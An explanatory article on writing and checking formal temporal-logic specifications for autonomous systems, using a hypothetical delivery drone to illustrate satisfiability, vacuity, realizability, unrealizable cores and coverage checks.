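# Writing Formal Specifications for Autonomous Systems: Correctness, Coverage and Change from Design to Operation

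## What a specification is, and where autonomous systems use one

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, of what a system must do. Computer scientists first wrote such statements about programs. Engineers now also write them for autonomous systems, such as drones, spacecraft, robots and driverless cars that make decisions independently of their operators. A specification lets engineers check a design before anyone builds it, produce tests, and monitor the system while it runs. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes an industry that still commonly relies on carefully worded prose and mostly limits formal specification to projects where a malfunction would have unacceptable consequences.

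### Requirement, formula and model

People use the word "specification" for several things that are better kept separate. A requirement is a statement, usually in ordinary language, of what people want from the system. A formal specification expresses one or more requirements in mathematical form. A system model describes which states the system can be in and how it moves between them. In *Specification* (2016), Rozier writes ϕ for the formal specification and M for the system model. Verification checks whether M satisfies ϕ, written M ⊨ ϕ.

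A trace is one possible sequence of system states. The model M satisfies the formula ϕ when ϕ is true of every trace that M allows, so a single trace that violates ϕ means that M does not satisfy it. M and ϕ are both mathematical objects, and whether ϕ captures what people wanted and whether M behaves like the real machine are separate questions. Sogokon and colleagues stress that a proof has no practical value if either ϕ or M fails in this respect.

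A hypothetical delivery drone illustrates the symbols. Its owner has two requirements: the drone must be on the ground within a minute of its battery running low, and it must land only on a free pad. Three true-or-false statements are enough to express both. *Low* is true when the battery is low, *pad* when a landing pad is free for the drone (its own presence on the pad does not count as occupying it), and *landed* when the drone is on the ground. The environment controls *low* and *pad*, because batteries drain and other drones can occupy pads. The drone controls only *landed*.

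What is missing is time, and temporal logic supplies it with a handful of operators.

| Operator | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later moment | G pad: a pad is free throughout |
| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later moment | F landed: the drone is on the ground sooner or later |
| X p ("next") | p holds one step from now | X landed: the drone is on the ground at the next step |
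| p U q ("until") | p holds until q does, and q does come | ¬landed U pad: the drone stays up until a pad is free, and one does become free |

Many papers draw G as a square and F as a diamond. Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) has these operators and treats time as a sequence of steps. Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) adds time limits, so F[0,60] p means "p holds at some moment within the next 60 seconds", counting from the moment at which the formula is evaluated. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) adds real-valued signals, which allows statements such as "the distance to the nearest obstacle is always at least two metres".

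The drone's requirements now become:

R1: G(low → F[0,60] landed). Whenever the battery is low, the drone is on the ground within 60 seconds.

R2: G(landed → pad). Whenever the drone is on the ground, it has a free pad.

The arrow is the "if … then" of logic, which is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false, so R1 requires nothing while the battery is healthy. Rules for real systems have much the same form. Schumann, Rozier and colleagues, in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (2013), wrote some for NASA's Swift, an experimental uncrewed electric aircraft with a 13-metre wingspan. One requires touchdown within 40 seconds of a landing command, though the numbers in these rules are only illustrative.

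Some requirements cannot be judged from a single trace. Checking "take the shortest route" means comparing the route taken with the other possible routes. Sogokon and colleagues give this requirement as an example of a hyperproperty, a property of whole sets of traces, which needs a different logic.

Logicians classify properties of single traces by how they can fail. A safety property says that something bad never happens. If a trace violates it, the violation occurs at a particular moment and nothing that follows can repair it. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. R2 is a safety property and F landed is a liveness property. R1 also contains an F, but its deadline makes it a safety property, because once 60 seconds have passed without a landing, the violation is final.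 The Wikipedia article *Safety and liveness properties* makes the same point about time bounds in general. Without the [0,60], no observer could ever report a violation of R1, however long the drone hovered with its battery running down.

Industry uses "safety" more loosely than logicians do. Sogokon and colleagues include deadlines, stability, the absence of oscillation and even plain eventualities, which a logician would classify as liveness, among the safety-critical requirements that engineers write.

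### One formula through the life of a system

Suppose the owner's engineers carry R1 from the first sketch to the last repair.

At the design stage, somebody has to write down what *low* in the formula stands for in the world. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson called such a note a "designation" in 1997, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* repeats their definition for students, an informal description of what a basic formal term means. Zave summarises that paper as saying that requirements are entirely about the environment. The designation for *low* is hard to write because, as Kulkarni, Schumann and Roychoudhury explain in *On-board Battery Monitoring and Prognostics for Electric-Propulsion Aircraft*, nobody can measure a battery's remaining capacity directly. It depends, in a highly non-linear way, on age, charging history, temperature and the current the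 motors draw. So *low* will have to mean something measurable, such as a voltage below some threshold for some number of seconds, or an estimate from a battery model.

The engineers also check the formulas on their own, before any model exists, to make sure that some trace can satisfy them and that some drone could satisfy them whatever the environment does. Rozier cites estimates from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that designers introduce about 70% of faults in the early phases, but that only 3.5% are found before integration and testing. A fault that survives until acceptance or operation costs 300 to 1,000 times as much to remove as one found at the start. These estimates are nominal and second-hand, but they explain why she wants formulas before there is code. Her example of this approach is LADEE, a NASA Moon mission whose team began with specified requirements, refined them against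 system models, and generated software from the verified models.

Next comes model checking, an automatic search of all behaviours of the model. The checker turns the formula round. The negation of R1 is

F(low ∧ G[0,60] ¬landed),

that is, at some moment the battery is low and the drone then stays off the ground for the next 60 seconds. The tool looks for a trace of M that fits this description. If there is one, the tool returns it as a counterexample: the battery goes low, say, when the drone is 90 seconds' flight from the nearest pad. The engineers can then change the route planner, correct the model, or decide that 60 was the wrong number. If there is no such trace, M satisfies R1. For a model with discrete states the search is fully automatic. For continuous motion the tools have to over-approximate what the machine can reach, and a counterexample may then be an artefact of the approximation.

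On the test bench, the engineers use R1 to choose situations worth trying, such as a battery that goes low at the worst moment of the route, and to decide whether a recorded flight passed. Rozier sees the difficulty here in moving between levels of abstraction. In the model *low* was simply true or false, but on the bench it has to be determined from a noisy voltage.

When the drone goes into service, a runtime monitor, which is an onboard program or circuit, checks the actual flight against R1. Rozier observes that nobody can exhaustively verify every subsystem of a modern autonomous machine, and that in practice engineers use more specifications for jobs like monitoring than for design-time proof. Specifications also need maintenance. If the company adopts a new type of battery or moves its pads further apart, somebody ought to check whether R1 is still the right specification. Rozier leaves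 open what good practice for maintaining specifications would look like.

### When no pilot is there to notice

Monitoring matters more when there is no pilot on board. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that pilots train to watch their engines and fuel and to estimate from experience how much flying time remains. Even so, aircraft have run out of fuel. A pilot who notices a strange vibration, or different readings on two altimeters, does not need a rule that covers it.

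An aircraft without a pilot needs system health management, which means detecting, diagnosing and responding to faults and abnormal conditions during operation. Detection establishes that a reading or behaviour is abnormal. Diagnosis identifies the cause, since a loss of propeller speed can mean a failing motor or a weak battery. Schumann and colleagues describe responses ranging from a change of mode, to a pre-programmed flight path when the communications link drops out, to a controlled emergency landing in a remote area. They add that unmanned aircraft also need health management because they often do not have to go through the rigorous and costly checks that regulators demand of commercial transports, so more faults are likely to be left in the software at take-off. In 2013 they judged the fault detection on most unmanned aircraft "very rudimentary".

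NASA has tested a rule close to R1 in flight. In a test reported by Kulkarni and colleagues, an eight-rotor drone circled a scaled-down airport pattern at the Ames Research Center while on-board monitors checked its battery. About 600 seconds in, the voltage had been under 14.2 volts for more than 10 consecutive seconds. The on-board logic sent air traffic control a request for immediate clearance to land, and the autopilot landed the drone. The chain from rule to response worked, but on a tethered aircraft and for a fault that its designers had expected and written a rule about. More recent flight tests by Ancel and colleagues (2024), aimed at drones over cities, keep the safety functions independent of the autopilot, so that the drone does not rely on the autopilot to catch its own mistakes.

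### Four ways for a correct formula to be wrong

Monitoring and proof can only check a machine against what someone wrote down. R1 and R2 look harmless, but together they show most of what can go wrong in a specification.

A drone with a low battery could land on a free pad, take off again at once, and repeat this every 50 seconds until the battery dies. This behavior satisfies R1, which only requires the drone to be on the ground at some moment within each 60 seconds, but the owner surely intended it to stay there. No checker will report a problem, because it compares the behavior only with the formula.

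Coverage concerns what the formulas leave out. A drone that never leaves a free pad satisfies both R1 and R2 but delivers no parcels. Neither formula covers the parcel or the people under the flight path. Engineers can add a formula for each omission they think of, but knowing when the list is complete is much harder.

Even experts make mistakes in formalisation, the step of translating English into symbols. In English, the second half of the Swift landing rule requires an aircraft that has lost its communications link to reach a loitering altitude of around 425 feet within 20 seconds. The printed formula joins the two cases, "if the link is fine, then touch down" and "if the link is lost, then loiter", with an *or*, where the English calls for an *and*. Grouped as its line breaks suggest, the formula can never be false, because the link is always either not lost or not fine, and an if-statement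 is true whenever its condition is false. A monitor built from it would never report a violation, whatever the aircraft did. The formula was an illustration in a paper, not flight code, but specialists in this logic helped write the paper.

Finally, a specification can become inadequate as conditions change. The 60-second limit in R1 is based on an assumption about how long a low battery lasts, but batteries run out sooner as they age and in cold weather. If the formula isn't updated, a drone that obeys R1 may still run out of power after 45 seconds.

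Rozier argued in 2016 that specification is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in formal methods and autonomy. Model checking is automatic once it has a model M and a specification ϕ, and synthesis, which constructs M from ϕ, may one day remove the need to write the model by hand. But both need ϕ, and no technique produces it from scratch. She calls the missing technique "LTL Genesis". Tools can mine formulas from existing code, but then, she says, the code becomes the specification, and early in a design there is no code to mine. At NASA, she reports, some critical systems never get what her community would call a formal set of requirements, and some projects define them only at the testing phase. Others have documents that mix the system's definition, its behaviour and legal argument, sometimes in one sentence.

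She works in the field and has tools of her own in it, and she qualifies her claim with "arguably". Her figures for working time show that people spent far longer preparing the inputs than computers spent checking them, but those inputs include the model as well as the formulas, so the figures do not show that specification in particular is the cause. Later sources agree with her main point. *Specification Engineering* (2025), by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, says there is a wealth of research on tools that take specifications as input but relatively little on how to come up with specifications or maintain them. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), writing the formula at all is still an open challenge when a machine perceives the world through learned representations.

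Chechik and colleagues report that 27 researchers who met for a week at Dagstuhl, Germany, in September 2025 to plan the future of the subject did not agree on what a specification is. Some meant a particular kind of document that describes a program's expected behaviour, while others would count nearly any software artefact, including code. They gave up on a definition and agreed instead to discuss whether a given specification is formal, readable, analysable or easy to modify, and what it is for. One working group compared traditional code contracts with "vibe coding", where the specification amounts to the history of prompts and feedback until the user is satisfied. Another noted that the field also has no shared definitions of specification quality.

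If code counts as its own specification, every program meets its specification, and checking whether it does (M ⊨ ϕ) is pointless. Proofs and monitors need a specification in the narrow sense, which is a requirement in exact mathematical form.

Evidence about the four difficulties comes in several kinds, and none can replace the others. Theorems give certainty about formulas, such as that no drone can guarantee both R1 and R2 if the pads may all stay occupied, but they can't establish that 60 seconds is the right number. Experiments measure how often people misread a formula, or how often a language model mistranslates a sentence, on tasks small enough for a laboratory. Project reports and interviews with engineers cover full-size real systems, usually as described by the people who did the work and without a comparison group. Accident records trace actual harm to a missing or mistaken requirement,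 though only for failures that somebody investigated. Monitors record every breach of the rules they check during operation, but evidence about rules that nobody wrote has to come from other sources.

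## Proofs that a set of requirements is consistent and can be met

Engineers can find the conflict between R1 and R2 before anyone builds the drone, because the conflict is in the formulas. Several automatic checks look for requirements that contradict each other, that contain parts with no effect, or that no machine could meet if its environment behaved adversarially.

### Satisfiability

A formula is satisfiable when at least one trace meets it. *LTL satisfiability checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2007) explains how an ordinary model checker can decide this. The engineers replace the model of the drone with a universal model, which allows every possible trace. With three true-or-false statements (*low*, *pad* and *landed*), there are eight combinations at each step, and the universal model can jump from any of them to any other. The engineers then give the checker ¬ϕ to verify, and it searches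 for a trace that violates ¬ϕ and therefore satisfies ϕ. If such a trace exists, the checker returns it as a counterexample to ¬ϕ, which proves that ϕ is satisfiable and gives the engineers a sample behaviour to look at. If the search finds nothing, no trace meets ϕ.

Plain LTL has no operator for R1's time limit. But if the engineers count time in one-second steps, LTL can express F[0,60] landed as "landed now, or at the next step, or at the one after that", and so on up to step 60.

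Rozier and Vardi recommend testing the satisfiability of ϕ, then ¬ϕ, then the conjunction of all the formulas, because each test catches a different mistake. If ϕ is unsatisfiable, every model will fail it, and engineers may spend weeks correcting a model that has nothing wrong with it. If ¬ϕ is unsatisfiable, ϕ is true of every trace, so every model passes, whether or not it is correct. This happens to G(b1 → F b2) when b1 and b2 are two ways of writing the same condition. The faulty Swift landing rule appears to be another case, although Rozier co-wrote the paper that printed it and had by then been recommending the test for six years.

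The joint test is needed because formulas that are fine one by one can still contradict each other. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSat*, give an example about a crop-irrigation controller, where f is the water flow in litres per minute:

φ1: G[0,100] F[10,40] (f ≥ 50). From every moment up to time 100, the flow reaches 50 at some point between 10 and 40 time units later.

φ2: G[0,120] (f ≥ 50 → F[0,10] G[0,30] (f < 5)). Whenever the flow reaches 50, then within 10 units it drops below 5 and stays there for another 30.

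A third formula caps the flow at 100. No signal meets all three, although each looks sensible on its own. In whole time steps, φ1 allows at most 30 readings in a row below 50, while φ2 requires 31 in a row below 5. Shortening the low-flow period in φ2 from 30 steps to 29 would remove the conflict. The STLSat solver finds the contradiction in under a second and returns φ1 and φ2 as the unsatisfiable core, a subset of the requirements that is contradictory even without the rest.

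Satisfiability checking can also find redundant requirements. A requirement is redundant if the others together with its negation are unsatisfiable, since then no behavior can satisfy the others and violate it. Engineers can also write a scenario as a formula and check whether the specification permits it, as *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) describes.

LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Time limits make the problem harder because a large number takes few characters to write. For example, "60" is two characters but stands for 60 steps. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) reports that satisfiability is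 EXPSPACE-complete for STL with bounded limits. For unrestricted MTL over continuous time, no algorithm can decide every case. *Satisfiability Checking of Multi-Variable TPTL with Unilateral Intervals Is PSPACE-Complete* (2023) proves that the problem is only PSPACE-complete, even in a richer logic, if every interval starts at zero or never ends. R1 meets this condition because its interval, [0,60], starts at zero.

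### How far to trust the tools

In 2006, Rozier and Vardi compared almost all the publicly available LTL tools and gave each up to four hours per formula. Explicit tools build an automaton for the formula state by state, while symbolic tools represent sets of states at once as compact decision diagrams. The test formulas included random ones of growing length and formulas describing a binary counter. Exactly one trace satisfies each counter formula, so the researchers knew in advance that these formulas were satisfiable.

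Most of the explicit tools crashed or ran out of time before the counter reached ten bits. On random formulas, most of them failed before length 60, while two symbolic tools, CadenceSMV and NuSMV, handled lengths above 200 in a few seconds. A third symbolic tool, SAL-SMC, also failed on counters beyond eight bits, so using a symbolic method did not guarantee success. More worryingly, several explicit tools returned wrong answers without warning. For the random formulas, an answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of CadenceSMV and NuSMV, which always agreed, so the comparison could not have exposed an error those two shared.

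Older rankings of LTL satisfiability solvers are out of date. Rozier and Vardi's *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* tests 30 symbolic encodings, finds that none is always best, and presents PANDA, a tool that runs several in parallel and stops at the first answer. A timeline in *SAT-Based Explicit LTL Reasoning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) puts an explicit solver, Aalta, in the lead by 2013 and the symbolic checker nuXmv ahead again in 2015, this time using SAT solvers (programs that decide whether a true-or-false formula can be true) instead of decision diagrams. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses BLACK, a solver from 2021. For requirements with time limits over continuous time, *MightyPPL* (2025) presents a tool that was mostly faster than its predecessor on problems from specification debugging, and *MightyPPL* (2026) finds only one other tool, Tempora, that also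 handles operators about the past. STLSat handles STL in discrete time and, like PANDA, runs different methods in parallel.

Solvers can still give wrong answers, though these had seemed to become rarer. *Fast LTL Satisfiability Checking by SAT Solvers* (2014) reports no disagreement between tools on 27,446 formulas. Zamponi and colleagues found that STLTree, a solver that Melani and colleagues had published a year earlier with a proof of correctness, could accept contradictory requirements. To save time, it skipped steps at which nothing new seemed to happen. In one small example, a condition had to hold at time 5, but the solver jumped from time 3 to time 5, mistakenly moved the obligation to time 7, and so missed a clash at time 5. Two of the three people who wrote STLTree also wrote the correction. Only the shortcut was unsound, and the proof for the basic method still stands. A project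 that depends on one of these verdicts has reason to run a second, independent solver.

### Vacuous passes

Suppose the drone's model M passes R1. The drone may always land in time, or the modeler may have forgotten to make the battery run down, so *low* is never true and R1 never requires anything. The second case is called a vacuous pass, because the specification holds only because part of it is never triggered.

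To detect one, the checker replaces part of the formula with something that makes the formula harder to satisfy, and then checks the model again. If the model still passes, the replaced part made no difference. R1 has two parts worth replacing:

- Put *false* in place of F[0,60] landed, and R1 becomes G ¬low. If M still passes, the battery never runs low in M.
- Put *true* in place of low, and R1 becomes G F[0,60] landed. If M still passes, the drone is on the ground at least once a minute whatever its battery is doing.

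The second replacement exposes the drone that never leaves its pad. Each replacement takes one more run of the model checker, so for an LTL formula the check stays in PSPACE. An engineer should know about a vacuous pass, but it isn't always a mistake, since a rule about a rare emergency may never apply in a model of normal flight. Rozier and Vardi point out that the vacuity checks of their time missed formulas that are true of every trace, which is another reason to test ¬ϕ.

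Checking for inherent vacuity requires no system model. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes inherent vacuity as a part of a specification that has no effect on whether any system satisfies the whole. The engineers make the same kind of replacement, then use a satisfiability solver to check whether any trace satisfies one version of the specification and violates the other. If none does, the part has no effect in any system. Suppose the drone's requirements still contain an older rule, G(low → F[0,30] landed). Any drone that lands within 30 seconds also lands within 60, so R1 adds nothing. One of the two time limits is probably out of date, but this check doesn't show which.

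For formulas with time limits, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) does such checks by testing satisfiability, and reports that ordinary LTL solvers are faster than timed ones when the formula's form allows them. Rozier and Vardi caution that inherent vacuity checking still misses many possible errors.

### Realizability as a game

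R1 and R2 are satisfiable together. A solver can satisfy both formulas with a trace on which the battery never runs low and the drone never lands. If the engineers require a low battery by adding F low, the solver can still satisfy the formulas by making a pad free at the right moment. Satisfiability is a weak test here because the solver sets every variable, including the battery level and whether pads are free, which the real drone doesn't control.

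A specification is realizable if some system can meet it whatever its environment does. Logicians treat this as a game. At each step the environment sets *low* and *pad*, and the drone sees them and then sets *landed*. The drone wins if the resulting trace satisfies the specification. A strategy is a rule that gives the drone's next move for every possible history, and the specification is realizable if some strategy wins against every sequence of environment moves.

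The algorithm starts from the losing states and works backwards. For R1 and R2, the drone only has to track how many seconds have passed since the oldest unanswered low-battery warning.

1. Suppose the warning has waited 60 seconds and the environment leaves no pad free. If the drone lands, it breaks R2. If it stays up, it breaks R1. The algorithm marks this position as lost.
2. Suppose the warning has waited 59 seconds and again no pad is free. Landing breaks R2, and staying up leads to the position just marked. This position is lost as well.
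3. The algorithm repeats the step for 58, 57 and so on, and reaches zero. The environment therefore wins from the start, by keeping the battery low and every pad occupied.

This proves that no drone can guarantee both requirements, however good its software or motors, whereas testing could only have shown that particular drones fail.

The engineers can now add an assumption, a statement about the environment on which the guarantees depend:

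A: G(low → F[0,60] pad). Whenever the battery is low, a pad is free at some moment within the next 60 seconds.

The specification becomes A → (R1 ∧ R2), and the drone has a very simple winning strategy, which is to be on the ground exactly when a pad is free. R2 then holds at every step. If the battery is low, A guarantees that a pad will be free within 60 seconds. The drone will be on the ground when the pad is free, so R1 holds too.

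The result depends on the drone seeing the state of the pads before it moves. If it had to commit first, the environment could take the pad away each time the drone chose to land and free it whenever the drone stayed up, and the drone would lose even with A. The game also lets the drone touch down the instant a pad becomes free. A more realistic version would include the time a descent takes, and A would then have to guarantee that a pad stays free for long enough. If A fails, the drone no longer has to meet any requirement, which leaves open what it should do when that happens in flight.

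Realizability is a stronger test than satisfiability and takes far more computation to check. For general LTL, the checker first has to build a deterministic automaton that tracks what remains of the formula to be fulfilled. The size of that automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the realizability problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. R1 and R2 needed only one counter because both are simple safety properties.

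### GR(1), and systems that break their own assumptions

Many tools therefore restrict what engineers can write, usually to Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). In this fragment of LTL, a specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. Each is a statement about the initial state, a rule relating one step to the next, or a goal of the form G F p, "p holds again and again forever". As long as the environment satisfies its initial conditions and step rules, the system must satisfy its own. If the environment also reaches all of its recurring goals, the system must reach all of its recurring goals too.

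Checkers can solve this game directly on the states of the system and environment, without constructing the huge automaton. For each of the system's goals in turn, the algorithm collects the states from which the system can either force its way to the goal or keep going while some recurring assumption stays unfulfilled. It discards states from which the system couldn't go on to the next goal, and repeats until nothing changes. The time this takes is quadratic in the size of the state space, according to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019). The state space itself still doubles with every true-or-false variable. Deadlines like the one in R1 don't fit the fragment directly, but engineers can encode them with a counter, as in the game above.

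A system also wins if an assumption stays unfulfilled, so it can win by stopping the environment from fulfilling it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a robot in a six-cell maze that has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that a moving obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners, so the obstacle must eventually get out of the robot's way. The sensible strategy is to wait for the obstacle to pass and then go through. Instead, a synthesis tool called slugs produced a strategy in which the robot waited until the obstacle had moved up, then drove into the lower left corner and stayed there forever. The obstacle could never visit that corner again, which made the assumption false. The specification "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" was therefore true without the robot having to reach its own goals.

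This can't happen in the drone's game, because the drone controls only *landed* and can't keep pads occupied. In a more detailed model, a drone could make A false by hovering where it stopped other drones from leaving their pads. The specification would then not require it to land.

Majumdar and colleagues propose an extra condition that the environment must still be able to reach its recurring goals, whatever has happened so far. Engineers can't add this as another GR(1) formula, because it concerns all the ways a history could continue, and a formula is evaluated on one trace at a time. They have to build it into the algorithm, which then needs one more level of iteration but still runs in quadratic time. The modified algorithm found the sensible strategy in the maze.

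### Unrealizable cores

A verdict of "unrealizable" on a specification with 25 guarantees doesn't show which of them cause the problem. An unrealizable core is a subset of the guarantees that no system can meet together, but that becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. For the drone, R1 and R2 form the core. It can meet R1 alone by staying on the ground and R2 alone by never landing.

To find a core, a tool discards groups of guarantees and checks whether the rest is still unrealizable. This works because adding guarantees can never make an unrealizable specification realizable. Maoz and Shalom (2021) give the example of a lift with three floors in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*. The lift must start at the bottom, move at most one floor at a time, answer every request, visit every floor again and again, and not go up when nobody has pressed a button. If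 nobody ever presses a button, the lift can't reach the upper floors. The specification has six cores, and the rule against going up without a request is the only guarantee that appears in all six. An engineer who wants to repair the specification by changing a single guarantee must therefore weaken or remove that one.

Maoz and Shalom also examined 40 unrealizable specifications that third-year students had written for Lego robots. The cores contained about 5 of 25 guarantees. Of the 40 specifications, 28 had more than one core and five had at least 50 cores, so an engineer who repairs the first core found may well have others to repair. The students were new to temporal logic, so these results may not apply to specifications written by professional engineers. Maoz and Shalom also acknowledge that they did not test whether people find the cores useful for understanding what went wrong.

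A core shows which guarantees conflict, but not how the environment can behave to make them impossible to meet together. The tools described in *Spectra* (2019) can also compute a counter-strategy, which is a plan for the environment's behavior that prevents every possible system from meeting all the guarantees, and let the engineer try out system responses to it. In the drone's counter-strategy, the environment keeps the battery low and the pads full.

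*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes two ways to repair an unrealizable specification, by strengthening its assumptions or weakening its guarantees. A strengthens the assumptions. The owner could instead weaken R2 by letting the drone land on any flat roof in an emergency. Either repair makes the specification realizable, and the right choice depends on the roofs, the pads and the people underneath.

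### A realizable specification can still be wrong

Assumptions make a specification easier to realize whether or not they are true. A is a claim about pads in a particular city, and a solver cannot check whether it is true there. If the assumptions contradict each other, every specification is realizable, because the system has to meet its requirements only when the assumptions hold, and they never do. Engineers should therefore also test the assumptions for satisfiability.

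These checks also fail to detect wrong numbers. If someone types 600 instead of 60 in R1, the drone is allowed ten minutes to land when its battery may last only one minute. But the formula and its negation are both satisfiable, the set is consistent, and with A it is realizable.

The drone that touches down and takes off again with a dying battery also survives every check. A solver will confirm that R1 and R2 permit this behaviour, but only if somebody thinks of the scenario and puts the question. Suppose somebody does, and adds a third requirement:

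R3: G((low ∧ landed) → X landed). A drone on the ground with a low battery is still on the ground at the next step.

Now the specification is unrealizable again, even with A. The environment can keep the battery low, free a pad, wait for the drone to land, and take the pad away at the next step. The drone must then stay on the ground to satisfy R3, which violates R2. Adding the assumption G((landed ∧ pad) → X pad) fixes this by requiring that a pad remain available while the drone is on it. This seems safe enough to assume, and the drone can return to its earlier strategy of being on the ground exactly when a pad is free.

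The realizability check immediately found that R3 conflicted with the other formulas, but it could not have suggested R3. Chechik and colleagues wrote after their 2025 seminar that little is understood about how to validate a specification against its user's intent.

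## Measuring whether a specification covers every behaviour

R3 was missing from the drone's specification until somebody thought of a drone that hops on and off its pad. Researchers have devised coverage measures to find such gaps without relying on somebody to think of them. Rozier calls coverage a complicated check because it has so many definitions, each needing its own method of measurement. The word "complete" causes much of the confusion. Some engineers call a specification complete when it states a response for every combination of inputs. Others mean that every part of the system model matters to at least one formula, or that somebody has considered every relevant situation in the world. Software can look for missing responses and for parts of a model that no formula depends on, but not for situations that nobody has described to it.

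### A response for every combination of inputs

The drone's environment has two yes-or-no conditions, *low* and *pad*, which make four combinations. An engineer can check by eye that each has a response. Ten conditions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million.

The Software Cost Reduction (SCR) method, which grew out of work on the US Navy's A-7 aircraft in the late 1970s, sets requirements out in tables. A condition table gives the value of one output for each mode of the system. For the drone, one row might look like this:

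| Mode | Land | Fly on |
|---|---|---|
| In flight | low ∧ pad | ¬low |

*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw) describes a tool that checks every such row for two properties. Coverage means that in every situation, at least one condition in the row is true. To test it, the tool joins the conditions with "or" and checks whether the result is always true. Here (low ∧ pad) ∨ ¬low is false when the battery is low and no pad is free, so the tool reports that case as missing. Disjointness means that no two conditions in a row can be true together, so the table never specifies two results for the same situation. Since each row belongs to its own mode, the tool checks many small formulas instead of a single very large one.

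Heitmeyer and colleagues tried the tool on the revised requirements for the A-7's flight program, which a team of computer scientists and a team of the engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed. The tool took 30 seconds to check 36 condition tables with 98 rows. It flagged 19 errors, of which 17 were genuine, all of them missing cases. Nine of these concerned a variable called Slewing, where the tables gave no behaviour for its third value. Another three came from a revision that had raised the number of steering phases from three to four without updating every table. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reviewer can spot an overlap by reading the table, but has to know every value a variable can take to spot a missing case. The document gave those values elsewhere or not at all.

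The researchers tested their own tool on a single document, but whether a third value is missing is a matter of fact. The check can't determine whether the response in a cell is the right one. For example, the drone's row would pass if somebody completed it by adding low ∧ ¬pad to "Fly on".

SCR also has tables for events, such as an operator pressing a switch. If an event table doesn't include an event, the variable keeps its old value. This default makes every event table complete by definition, so the Coverage check applies only to condition tables. As a result, the tool can't distinguish an event that should change nothing from one that somebody forgot.

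Some inputs are also easy to leave out of a table. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) describes a list of completeness criteria for software that controls physical processes, which grew from 26 entries in the mid-1980s to nearly 60 by 2000. Leveson and her colleagues derived many of them by going through the parts of a control loop and through past accidents. As in SCR, every state must have a response for every possible input, but it must also have one for when no input arrives for a given time. The drone learns about pads from radio messages, and a table with all four combinations of *low* and *pad* doesn't include the case where the drone hears nothing from the pad for ten seconds.

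Other criteria cover whether the software uses all the information from its sensors, whether there are legal outputs it never produces, how old a reading may be, and what happens at start-up and shutdown. Leveson says most accidents happen then or during changes of operating mode. Engineers turned the criteria into checklists for systems including radar and the Japanese module of the space station. They told the researchers that the criteria were very useful for finding flaws but difficult to apply as a checklist. Leveson warns that meeting the criteria for inputs doesn't guarantee that the specification contains every assumption about the environment.

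### Parts of the model that no formula depends on

Once there is a model and it satisfies every formula, engineers can look for gaps by damaging the model. Testers usually measure coverage by counting the states that their tests visited, but a model checker visits all of them, so that count would always be 100%. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, build on an earlier proposal by Hoskote and colleagues: flip one signal in one state of the model, from true to false or the reverse, and see whether the specification fails. If it still holds, it doesn't cover that signal in that state. (A check for vacuous passes does the opposite, changing the formula and leaving the model alone.)

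Suppose the engineers model a single emergency in which the battery goes low in the air and stays low, and the drone lands on a free pad and remains there with its motors off. The model has an extra signal, *motors*, that is true while the motors run. Flipping *motors* in the final state leaves the drone on the pad with its rotors turning. R1 and R2 still hold, because *motors* appears in neither. The check therefore reports *motors* as uncovered in that state, which might prompt somebody to ask whether the rotors could injure the person who collects the parcel.

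The drone spends many seconds in that final state, and the result can depend on whether the flip applies to all of them. Chockler and colleagues distinguish structure coverage, which flips the signal at every visit to the state, from node coverage, which flips it at only one visit. If the signal *landed* is false at every visit, the drone never lands and R1 fails, so *landed* has structure coverage. If it is false for just one second, the drone has briefly left its pad and returned. R1 and R2 both still hold, so *landed* has no node coverage.

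That hop is a mild form of the loophole that all the consistency checks missed. Node coverage reveals it without anyone having to think of the scenario, although an engineer still has to work out what "*landed* is uncovered in the final state" means in practice. Adding R3 to the specification closes the gap, because the one-second flip violates R3.

Flipping a single visit can break a formula that still holds when every visit is flipped, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a model has one repeating state, where p is true. The formula G p ∨ G ¬p requires p to keep the same value forever, so a single flip breaks it but flipping every visit does not. The formula F p requires p to be true at least once, so it fails only if every visit is flipped. Chockler and colleagues therefore define tree coverage, which allows any selection of visits to be flipped and so includes both cases.

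All this can be computed without rerunning the model checker for every state, which would be far too slow for a large model. The checker has already combined the model with an automaton that accepts violations of ϕ, and found no complete violation. In doing so, it has computed which combined states are reachable from the start, and from which ones a violation could continue forever. A state has node coverage if flipping the signal there would connect these two sets. The paper describes an implementation in COSPAN, the engine of the commercial verification tool FormalCheck.

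Chockler and colleagues point out that a signal may be uncovered because the system contains something redundant, in which case the engineers should simplify the design and leave the specification alone. Nor is 100% coverage a sensible target, because a specification that fixed every signal in every state would be a second copy of the design and would probably contain the same mistakes. For a similar reason, Chockler and colleagues reject a rival measure under which a well-covered system has to closely resemble a model built from its specification. They want specifications to be much more abstract than the systems they describe.

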